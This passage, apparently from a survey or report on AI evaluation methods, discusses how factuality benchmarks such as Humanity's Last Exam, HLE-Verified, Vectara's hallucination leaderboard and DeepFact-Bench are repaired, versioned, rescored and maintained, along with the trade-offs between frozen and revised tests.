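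Many errors evidently remained after the bounty. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* attributes this partly to the original review, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check it fully. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller, vetted set. A bounty covers only the questions that volunteers choose to examine, and a specialized question may attract nobody who can check it.

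The HLE team then released HLE-Rolling, a separate version that it keeps updating. According to Scale Labs, the September 17, 2026 version followed a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. Its stated purpose is to give researchers a benchmark to switch to when models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original, the point at which faulty questions prevent further improvement. The update also replaced some easy questions with harder ones that the team had held back. Corrections could therefore raise a model's score while the new questions lower it, much as happened with SimpleQA Verified.

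### Item-by-item repair in HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified*, the February 2026 revision by a team at Alibaba, checked the question, final answer and written solution separately for all 2,500 questions, because a well-worded question can have a wrong answer and a right answer can come with a faulty solution. The solutions don't affect scoring, but a contradiction between a solution and its answer is a useful sign of an error.

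The work had two stages.

1. **Checking.** Outside experts judged each of the three parts. Several AI models then tried each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the stored one. Internal experts made the decision, and kept a question unchanged only if there was positive evidence for both the question and the answer. This left 668 questions.

2. **Repairing.** Two expert teams independently proposed corrections for questions that seemed fixable. Models could suggest repairs too, but internal experts chose or combined the proposals. They had to preserve what the question was meant to test and make as few edits as possible. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

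The other 689 questions remain "uncertain", each with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Keeping them with notes is better than silently deleting them, but 689 is not a count of bad questions, because the repair stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and questions from fields where correctness is harder to establish went into the uncertain set. Among questions that failed the initial check, roughly 67% to 77% of the question statements in engineering, the humanities and several other fields were labeled uncertain.

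The team defends this caution by arguing that a faulty question can bias comparisons, while leaving out a sound one mainly reduces coverage. However, most of the lost coverage is in a few subjects. The 1,811 approved questions have cleaner answers, but a larger share of them are about mathematics and natural science than in the full set.

One repaired question shows how hard it can be to tell a wrong answer from one that is right under a different reading. The question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The stored answer was "less than 1", because different routines on a graphics chip produce slightly different numbers. The revisers changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. The original answer could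 be right on real hardware, so a safer repair would have been to state in the question that the arithmetic is exact.

### What the repairs did to model scores

The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer the team changed.

| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
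| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained 8 to 12 points overall, and the ranking stayed the same except for one broken tie. For most models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. If scores on the other questions stayed constant, the team must have changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. That is well below the 46% of all questions in the revised group, which also includes questions where only the solution needed correction.

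After revision, the seven models score between 43% and 53% on the changed questions. On the other three-quarters of the questions, scores calculated from the same figures range more widely, from about 24% for Grok 4.1 to 48% for Gemini 3 Pro. One likely reason for the narrower range on the changed questions is that the checking stage, like a disagreement audit, drew attention to questions where several models rejected the stored answer. If those models were right, they all gained when the experts corrected it.

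This pattern doesn't show that the repairs are wrong, since experts made the decisions. But the gains also don't show how far scores would rise if every error were found. The uncertain set hasn't been repaired and probably contains more faults, and correcting shared errors could lower scores.

Revision also improved the models' calibration, or how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. After faulty question statements were repaired, the models' stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points on average. Low confidence might therefore help maintainers find badly worded questions, although difficult questions can cause it too.

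### Repairs by researchers who use a benchmark

Users sometimes correct a benchmark after noticing its faults while testing their own systems. Scales and colleagues did this for QUEST-LOFT, whose answers are lists of Wikipedia pages. For each question, they combined the benchmark's answers with those from every system they were testing. They then checked each candidate by hand against excerpts, full articles and other websites, and reported all their results using the revised lists.

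Pooling the answers of several systems is fairer than letting one system alone challenge the labels. It also covers stored answers that the systems accepted, so it can catch some shared errors. It still misses any correct answer that is neither in the stored list nor in any system's output, and a later system that finds that answer would lose a point.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) made more extensive repairs to AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions with a clearer rewrite and an answer for each reading. Some questions weren't really ambiguous, some rewrites still allowed several answers, and others led to the same answer. The researchers selected 96 of the questions and wrote four new ones, then split, merged, removed or added rewrites until each set of answers was right. The resulting 100 questions are few enough to check thoroughly but too few to detect modest differences between models.

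### Renewing the questions

Correcting labels once does little for benchmarks about current events. FreshQA updates its answers, and RealTime QA regularly adds new questions. Haas and colleagues group both with benchmarks that test how well systems use search to find information newer than their training data. On the day a new question appears, its answer can't have been in an existing model's training data.

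Benchmarks that track current facts need updating indefinitely. Even if FreshQA's maintainers have promised regular updates, its answers will go out of date like those of any other benchmark if they stop updating it. In RealTime QA, a model tested in March and a model tested in June answer questions about different news, so a difference in their scores may come from the difficulty of the questions unless somebody runs both models on the same set.

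Other benchmarks avoid the need for updates by asking only about facts that don't change or are tied to a specific date, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* does in its test of model memory. Such questions work for testing memory but not for testing whether a system can answer questions about current news.

### Replacing Vectara's leaderboard

In late 2025 the company Vectara replaced the dataset behind its hallucination leaderboard, which ranks language models by how often their summaries of supplied articles contain unsupported statements. Vectara explains that the best models had clustered near the top of the old ranking, so it no longer separated them well. The new set has more than 7,700 articles instead of 1,000, and they are longer and cover a wider range of subjects. Roughly half are difficult material such as technical manuals. Vectara keeps the articles private and says the new data prevent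 models from overfitting to a single style of evaluation.

Vectara retested many current models and left out those no longer in wide use. The retested models' hallucination rates were much higher than before, as the company had expected. The lowest was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. Vectara also revised the instructions, which now forbid inferences and limit a summary to 20% of the article's length, so the higher rates can't be attributed to the articles alone. Nor do they mean that the models had become less reliable.

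Replacing the articles also did not remove one possible source of error, Vectara's own detection model. The leaderboard has no stored labels, so this detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries, nearly all the hallucinations recorded for the top model could be false alarms. Longer, more technical articles could make the problem worse. To find these errors, people would have to check a random sample of the detector's results, including summaries it accepted.

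### Comparing the strategies

| Strategy | Faults it can remove | Use of old scores | Exposure of answers to training | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild and freeze (SimpleQA Verified) | Known label errors, ambiguity, duplicates, rigid grading | Models must take the new test | High, since the set is public and fixed | A research team, once |
| Repair items (HLE-Verified) | Wrong answers, faulty wording and faulty solutions | Results on unchanged items remain usable | High, and old answers stay online | Experts in each subject |
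| Renew questions (RealTime QA, HLE-Rolling) | Expired or overused questions, plus errors found along the way | Fair comparisons need a shared set of questions | Low for new questions at first | Maintainers, for as long as the test runs |
| Replace everything (Vectara) | Faults in the old material | Old and new scores aren't comparable | Low if the new set stays private | The owner, with little outside checking |

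Item-by-item repair seems the best choice for a factuality benchmark with many sound questions, because it fixes wrong labels and keeps the rest. Researchers can also regrade saved responses when only the answer changed. Audit-then-score is a version of this strategy that uses disputes from the systems under test to select which items to repair.

Public corrections also offer a limited test for memorized answers. A model that gives the old, wrong answer to a corrected question may have learned the original answer key. But it may instead have been trained on the same faulty source the annotator used, so a single match is weak evidence. Reproducing many unrelated errors from one benchmark would be much stronger evidence of memorization. Keeping a test set private makes memorization less likely, but outsiders can't inspect the items and challenge their labels.

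Older versions often stay in use, which helps with continuity but divides results between versions. *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* describes a public test suite that offers both sets, so a developer can run a new model on each. HLE is split among more versions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has published results on the 2,158 text-only questions of the May 2025 revision. Its current index uses a 1,000-question set called HLE-Diamond and lists the full HLE as a legacy test, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

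### What is missing without a comparison group

Nobody ran these strategies side by side on the same faulty benchmark. Haas and colleagues changed the questions, the answers and the grader, while Vectara changed the articles and the instructions. The results show how scores moved under each combination of changes, but not whether another strategy would have produced a more accurate benchmark for the same effort. The known cases are also mostly popular benchmarks, which attract enough critics and experts to get repaired, so they provide little evidence about what happens to obscure ones.

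*HLE-Verified* comes closest to a controlled comparison because it tested the same models on the same questions before and after revision. But its team chose which questions to change after seeing models' answers, and had no independent answer key to check the repairs against. To compare strategies, researchers could randomly assign a benchmark's questions to expert repair, repair after model challenges, or no change, with equal working time for both kinds of repair. Annotators who don't know which group each question came from could then relabel a random sample from every group to show which approach left the fewest errors.

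HLE allows an easier partial check, because FutureHouse, the HLE team and Alibaba's team have all reviewed questions from it. Researchers could compare their decisions on the questions that more than one group examined. Frequent conflicts would show that whether a question counts as "verified" depends heavily on who reviews it. Agreement would be encouraging if the groups hadn't relied on each other's corrections or on the same AI models.

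## Recording versions and comparing scores across them

Two scores are comparable only if the same labels produced both, or if someone has worked out how much the difference in labels affects the scores. Readers can easily lose track of which labels produced a score, as MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations, shows. While Ye and colleagues were finishing their paper auditing version 1.0, the benchmark's makers began releasing versions 1.1 and 1.2. Academic and industry evaluations, including the results Anthropic published when it launched Claude for Healthcare, still treated 1.0 as the standard.

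The audit's corrections raised leading models' scores by at least 16 points. If the official revisions have even half that effect, a weaker model tested on version 1.2 could appear to beat a stronger one tested on 1.0.

Ye and colleagues stayed with version 1.0 partly to keep their results comparable with other work. That makes sense for an audit of the labels people are using. But everyone who reports a new result has the same reason to stay with the old version, so a faulty version can remain the standard long after its makers have replaced it.

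### What a revision record holds

A revision record is the entry maintainers write when they change a label. It should let someone who doubts the change follow the whole dispute. Huang and colleagues published much of the information needed for a record on SciFact's claim about the gene CHEK2. The table arranges that information as SciFact's maintainers might record it and marks what is missing.

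| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" (identifier missing) |
| Old label | True |
| Old rationale | A study of 1,577 patients and 1,513 controls found no convincing association for common variants |
| New label | False, a category that here includes "inconclusive" |
| New rationale | The abstract supports the claim only for common variants, and a rare variant raises the risk |
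| Evidence and its dates | The original abstract, plus "clinical genetics literature" with no study or date |
| Challenger | DeepFact-Eval |
| Who decided, and when | The research team's reviewers (names and date missing) |
| Reason for the change | The stored evidence never supported the label |
| Versions | Missing (the last version with the old label and the first with the new one) |

The most serious gap is the missing study. Without it, a sceptic can confirm from the abstract that the old label was too strong, but can't check the broader statement about clinical genetics.

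*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a set of 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, avoids this gap. Each item stores the web address of its source, the date of access, the exact sentence that supports the answer and the date from which the rule applies. A program regularly fetches the source again and checks that the sentence is still there. Even so, an answer about acute rheumatic fever was out of date until it was corrected in October 2026. The check can't prove that an answer is current, because a sentence can stay online unchanged after a newer guideline has replaced it.

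A benchmark's changelog needs to record rejected challenges as well as accepted ones. Huang and colleagues promise changelogs of accepted revisions, but readers can't tell from those alone how often the auditor sides with the challenger. The next auditor would also have to repeat the work when another verifier raises an objection that was already rejected.

Unresolved label conflicts are worth keeping for similar reasons. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined public datasets of "skills" (installable instruction packages for AI agents) and found 34 packages that the datasets labeled both malicious and harmless. They left these packages out of the scoring without choosing a label, but kept them on file for later checks.

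### Which changes need a new version number

Software developers often use three-part version numbers, such as 2.1.3. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes how MTEB, a widely used framework for testing embedding models (which turn text into numerical representations), adapts this system. The first number changes when an update may break older code, the second when the maintainers add tasks or datasets without affecting existing results, and the third when they fix bugs or update documentation.

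This system has no obvious place for a corrected label. A wrong label looks like a bug, so maintainers could record its correction as a change in the third number. Users tend to ignore such changes, but correcting a label alters scores.

Similarly, readers can't tell from Epstein's version numbers which scores are comparable, and have to rely on a note under the release table. Releases 1.1 and 1.2 changed how some items were scored, 1.3 and 1.4 only added models, and 1.4.1 corrected the rheumatic fever answer. Scores from 1.2 can therefore be compared with those from 1.3 but not with those from 1.1.

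*EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning in power grid protection, is stricter and requires a new version after any change to the labels, the metrics or the set of valid items. Results that the change doesn't affect keep their old version number, so nobody has to rerun them. A factuality benchmark could combine the two systems by changing the first number whenever an existing score could change, even if only one label changed.

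Version numbers depend on maintainers remembering to update them. *RealVuln* (2026), which tests programs that search code for security flaws, also identifies each release by a hash, a short code computed from the labels, the test material and the prompts. Changing one label changes the hash, so an unannounced edit is easy to detect. The hash doesn't show what changed or by how much, so it works best alongside a changelog.

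Graders also need versions. *ROSE* (2026), a method for grading database queries with a language model, attaches the grading model's name and release month to each score. Its maintainers replace the grading model only if a candidate agrees better with experts on all four measures, and they keep the earlier scores under the old tag. The same practice would suit free-text questions, where a new grader can change a score even if every stored answer stays the same.

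### Rescoring old answers

Suppose the maintainers of a 1,000-item benchmark change 60 labels. An older model scored 82.0% on version 1, and a newer model scores 86.0% on version 2. Part of the four-point gap may come from the new labels.

If the maintainers kept the older model's answers, they can score them again without running the model. On the 60 changed items, its answers match 15 of the old labels and 45 of the new ones. It loses credit for 15 items and gains credit for 45, so its total rises from 820 to 850, or 85.0%. The gap shrinks to one point. In general, if *g* answers become correct and *l* become incorrect on a benchmark of *N* items,

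$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{g-l}{N}$$

Without the stored answers, we would know only that the older model would score between 76% and 88% on version 2, because changing 60 labels can move a score by at most six points in either direction. That range is too wide to show which model is better.

Scoring the newer model on version 1 is also useful. Suppose its answers match 50 of the new labels and 10 of the old ones.

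| | Version 1 labels | Version 2 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| Newer model | 82.0% | 86.0% |

The two models tie on the old labels, so the newer model's lead depends entirely on the corrections. If its own challenges led to those corrections, even the one-point lead is suspect. The lead is also only ten items. If there were 100 items that only one model got right, 55 for the newer model and 45 for the older, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time.

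Maintainers can rescore stored replies only if the new version would have given the model the same input. Before Epstein corrected the rheumatic fever answer, models had answered each question twice, once without help and once with the text of the relevant rule. Epstein rescored the stored replies given without help but left the other condition unmeasured, presumably because its prompts contained the outdated rule. Similarly, maintainers can reuse a verifier's verdict after changing a label, but not after rewording the claim.

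This may explain why researchers give different advice about comparing versions. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on long computer tasks, recommends comparing scores only within one release. An updated website or program could change what an agent does, so the agent's old run doesn't show how it would perform now. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) instead recommends reporting results on several versions and documenting the differences. This approach suits a factuality benchmark whose claims stay fixed while the labels change.

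An archived verdict should be rescored if the old label was wrong from the start, but not if the label was reasonable when the model gave its verdict. The archive therefore needs each full response and its date. It should also keep the original verdict, because a verdict stored only as "unsupported" can't be rescored if a later version scores "contradictory" and "inconclusive" separately.

### When regrading goes wrong

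Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, regraded saved runs from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with newer versions of its grading program. Even a correct, well-announced update to the banking tasks changed the rankings. No passing run became a failure, but Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

An update to the airline tasks changed the grading criteria for 14 of 50 tasks. It flipped 77 of 800 results, some in each direction, and reversed the ranking of two models. The changelog listed the task fixes but included no warning that older scores were no longer comparable with new ones.

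In the telecom tasks, the program did not detect the mode in which four files had been recorded, so it rebuilt the test environment without some of the necessary tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual steps but no error, and it reported the new scores as usual.

Liu notes that question-answering benchmarks are less prone to these problems because they compare an answer with a reference only once. Rescoring stored verdicts can still fail if, for example, the item numbers have changed. An easy precaution is to regrade the archive with the old labels first, which should reproduce the published score exactly. Liu also recommends using a fixed version of the grading program and publishing a list of every result that a regrade changed.

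Maintainers may publish a correction without updating the scores. Liu reported three other errors to the maintainers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, including one that had left about half of one agent's runs ungraded. The maintainers confirmed all three within five weeks and added notes to the leaderboard. They didn't change the archived scores, so anyone who copies a score without its note will repeat the error.

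### DeepFact-Bench's rules for updates

Huang and colleagues plan to let AI agents audit most future challenges to DeepFact-Bench, with occasional checks by experts. They will start an audit only if a new verifier is more accurate than the current labels on the micro-golds, which are hidden claims with known answers. They will release accepted changes in batches, and experts will audit the benchmark again once the changes exceed about 5% of the verdicts.

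A verifier could pass the entry test while wrongly rejecting about half of the true micro-golds. The current labels are right on 130 of the 143 micro-golds, so a challenger needs 131. Because 120 of the micro-golds are false, a verifier that rejects all of those needs to accept only 11 of the 23 true ones. Such a verifier would probably dispute about half of the benchmark's "supported" labels, most of them correct. Requiring a minimum accuracy on true claims as well would keep it out.

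The 5% rule limits how much agents can change the benchmark on their own, but 5% of 944 claims is about 47 labels. If a quarter of those changes were mistakes, the benchmark would gain about 12 wrong labels before any expert reviewed them, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two verifiers whose scores differ by one point. A strong challenger could also reach the threshold at once, since experts changed at least 36 of the 143 micro-gold labels (25%) in the first audit round.

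Huang and colleagues also plan to track accuracy on hidden micro-golds to detect whether the labels are getting worse. They can't reuse the existing ones with the same experts, who learned during the final quality check which claims were micro-golds. A later test would need new ones, preferably with more true claims and more naturally occurring errors.

Updating can stop when the audit budget runs out, when accuracy on the micro-golds levels off above a target, or at a date set in advance. Elsewhere in the paper, the goal is 100% accuracy on the micro-golds. The experts accepted only 142 of the 143 stored answers, so reaching 100% may require deciding whether the remaining answer is right. Every reported result must name its version, and comparisons over time must use either a frozen version or archived answers rescored on a named version.

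### The case for frozen tests

The simplest alternative is never to change the labels. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) credits this kind of stability for much of the success of PASCAL VOC, a yearly image-recognition challenge that ran from 2005 to 2012. The organisers kept the categories and rules steady and scored entries on a central server, so researchers could repeat comparisons and track progress.

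A frozen factuality benchmark would have the same advantages even with some wrong labels, as long as the errors don't help some models more than others.

Freezing labels also makes it harder for interested parties to influence the results. If labels can change, a company could submit hundreds of well-argued objections, all to labels its model failed to match, and gain an unfair advantage even if every objection were correct.

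Maintainers can have interests too, or change their minds after seeing the results. Epstein planned to test whether the leading model's accuracy was clearly above or below 90%, then raised the threshold to 95% after seeing results from version 1.2. The stated clinical reason was that an error rate of one in ten is too high for rules that decide subsidies and vaccines. In the current version, the leading model's 95% interval runs from 87.1% to 96.0%, so its accuracy is not clearly above or below either threshold. Readers can judge the change because Epstein disclosed it with its date and reason.

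Those who favor revision can reply that a benchmark's maintainers can freeze each version and still make corrections in later ones. RealVuln's maintainers keep old results and display them beside new ones. Anyone can reproduce a score on the version it came from, and rescoring allows comparison across versions. This largely answers the objections about reproducibility and moving targets.

Recording versions doesn't fully answer the objection about interested parties, because each new version still depends on who submitted challenges. Developers can also report only the version on which their model scores best. Maintainers could require scores on both the latest version and a shared older one. They could also publish revisions on fixed dates, so that nobody can time a correction to suit a product launch. Freezing a benchmark has a related weakness, because its builders made many similar choices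 before publication, often without recording them.

### Public corrections and private answers

A public revision log contains correct answers with explanations, often for the items that models and annotators found hardest. Developers may include the log in training data, deliberately or not. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, note that such contamination can sometimes be detected but never undone. They keep the test items of their 30-language benchmark private and release only examples from outside the test.

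Verifiers that search the web could find the log during the test, which is a more immediate problem. DeepFact-Eval uses Google Search, and DeepFact-Bench publishes a rationale for every label. A fair test would have to block the benchmark's pages and any copies of them.

Private items avoid most of this, but outsiders can't challenge them. Epstein publishes 30 of the 142 questions and withholds the other 112. One general practitioner wrote all the answers, and no one has independently reviewed them. The withheld answers may well be accurate, but readers can't check them.

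As a compromise, the maintainers could publish complete records for a public part of the benchmark and let outside auditors inspect the private part under a confidentiality agreement. When they retire a version, they could release its private records too. Outsiders could then check old rulings, though too late to affect the scores in use at the time.

### Who keeps benchmarks up to date

Revision takes money and, above all, expert time. Running DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs about $1.16 per claim, or $720 for the 621 test claims. Checking claims in groups of ten reduces the total to about $130, but accuracy falls from 83.4% to 76.3%, so auditors would probably have to review more bad challenges. Each expert ruling adds perhaps seven or eight minutes.

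In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one regularly updated a benchmark. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none.

They mostly blamed the cost and a lack of incentives. One had intended to maintain a benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it. Another needed new data on mental health that was hard to obtain. The developer who did make updates estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset and treated benchmark building as a recurring cost. Those working in industry said their companies relied on constantly adapted internal tests instead of published benchmarks. Li and colleagues found no shared norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark.

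Five interviews can't show how common neglect is. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and social media, and even in a random sample, four out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 28% to 99%. The questions also concerned changes in the meaning of safety, not wrong labels. The participants worked on topics such as bias and mental health, where experts often disagree about the right answer, so factual labels may be easier to maintain.

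The developers' reasons are more informative than the count. Li and colleagues warn that participants may have wanted to appear competent, but that would make them less likely to admit neglecting their benchmarks. A challenge procedure might partly solve the problem of the developer who heard nothing from users, because every objection would be evidence that somebody is using the benchmark. It would also create more work, and the developers already lacked the time and money for updates.

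Neglected datasets can stay in use for years. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir et al., 2026) reviews samples from 12 Icelandic test sets, most of them in use on two public leaderboards. In one reading test, the correct answer is the country Turkey, but the Icelandic text uses the word for the bird. Another dataset pairs a passage about Kim Jong-Un with a question about the capital of Bolivia, and the stored answer is about Kim. The makers of that dataset built it for research on finding relevant texts, and a leaderboard later adopted it as a benchmark.

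In a machine-translated version of the HellaSwag benchmark, the reviewers found no valid item among the 250 they sampled. EuroEval, which runs one of the leaderboards, lists this version as unofficial and apparently doesn't publish results for it, but anyone can still run it with EuroEval's software. Ingimundarson and colleagues want the owners to revise and re-release such datasets where possible. If nobody will do that, a leaderboard can at least remove the dataset or state beside each score when someone last checked the labels.
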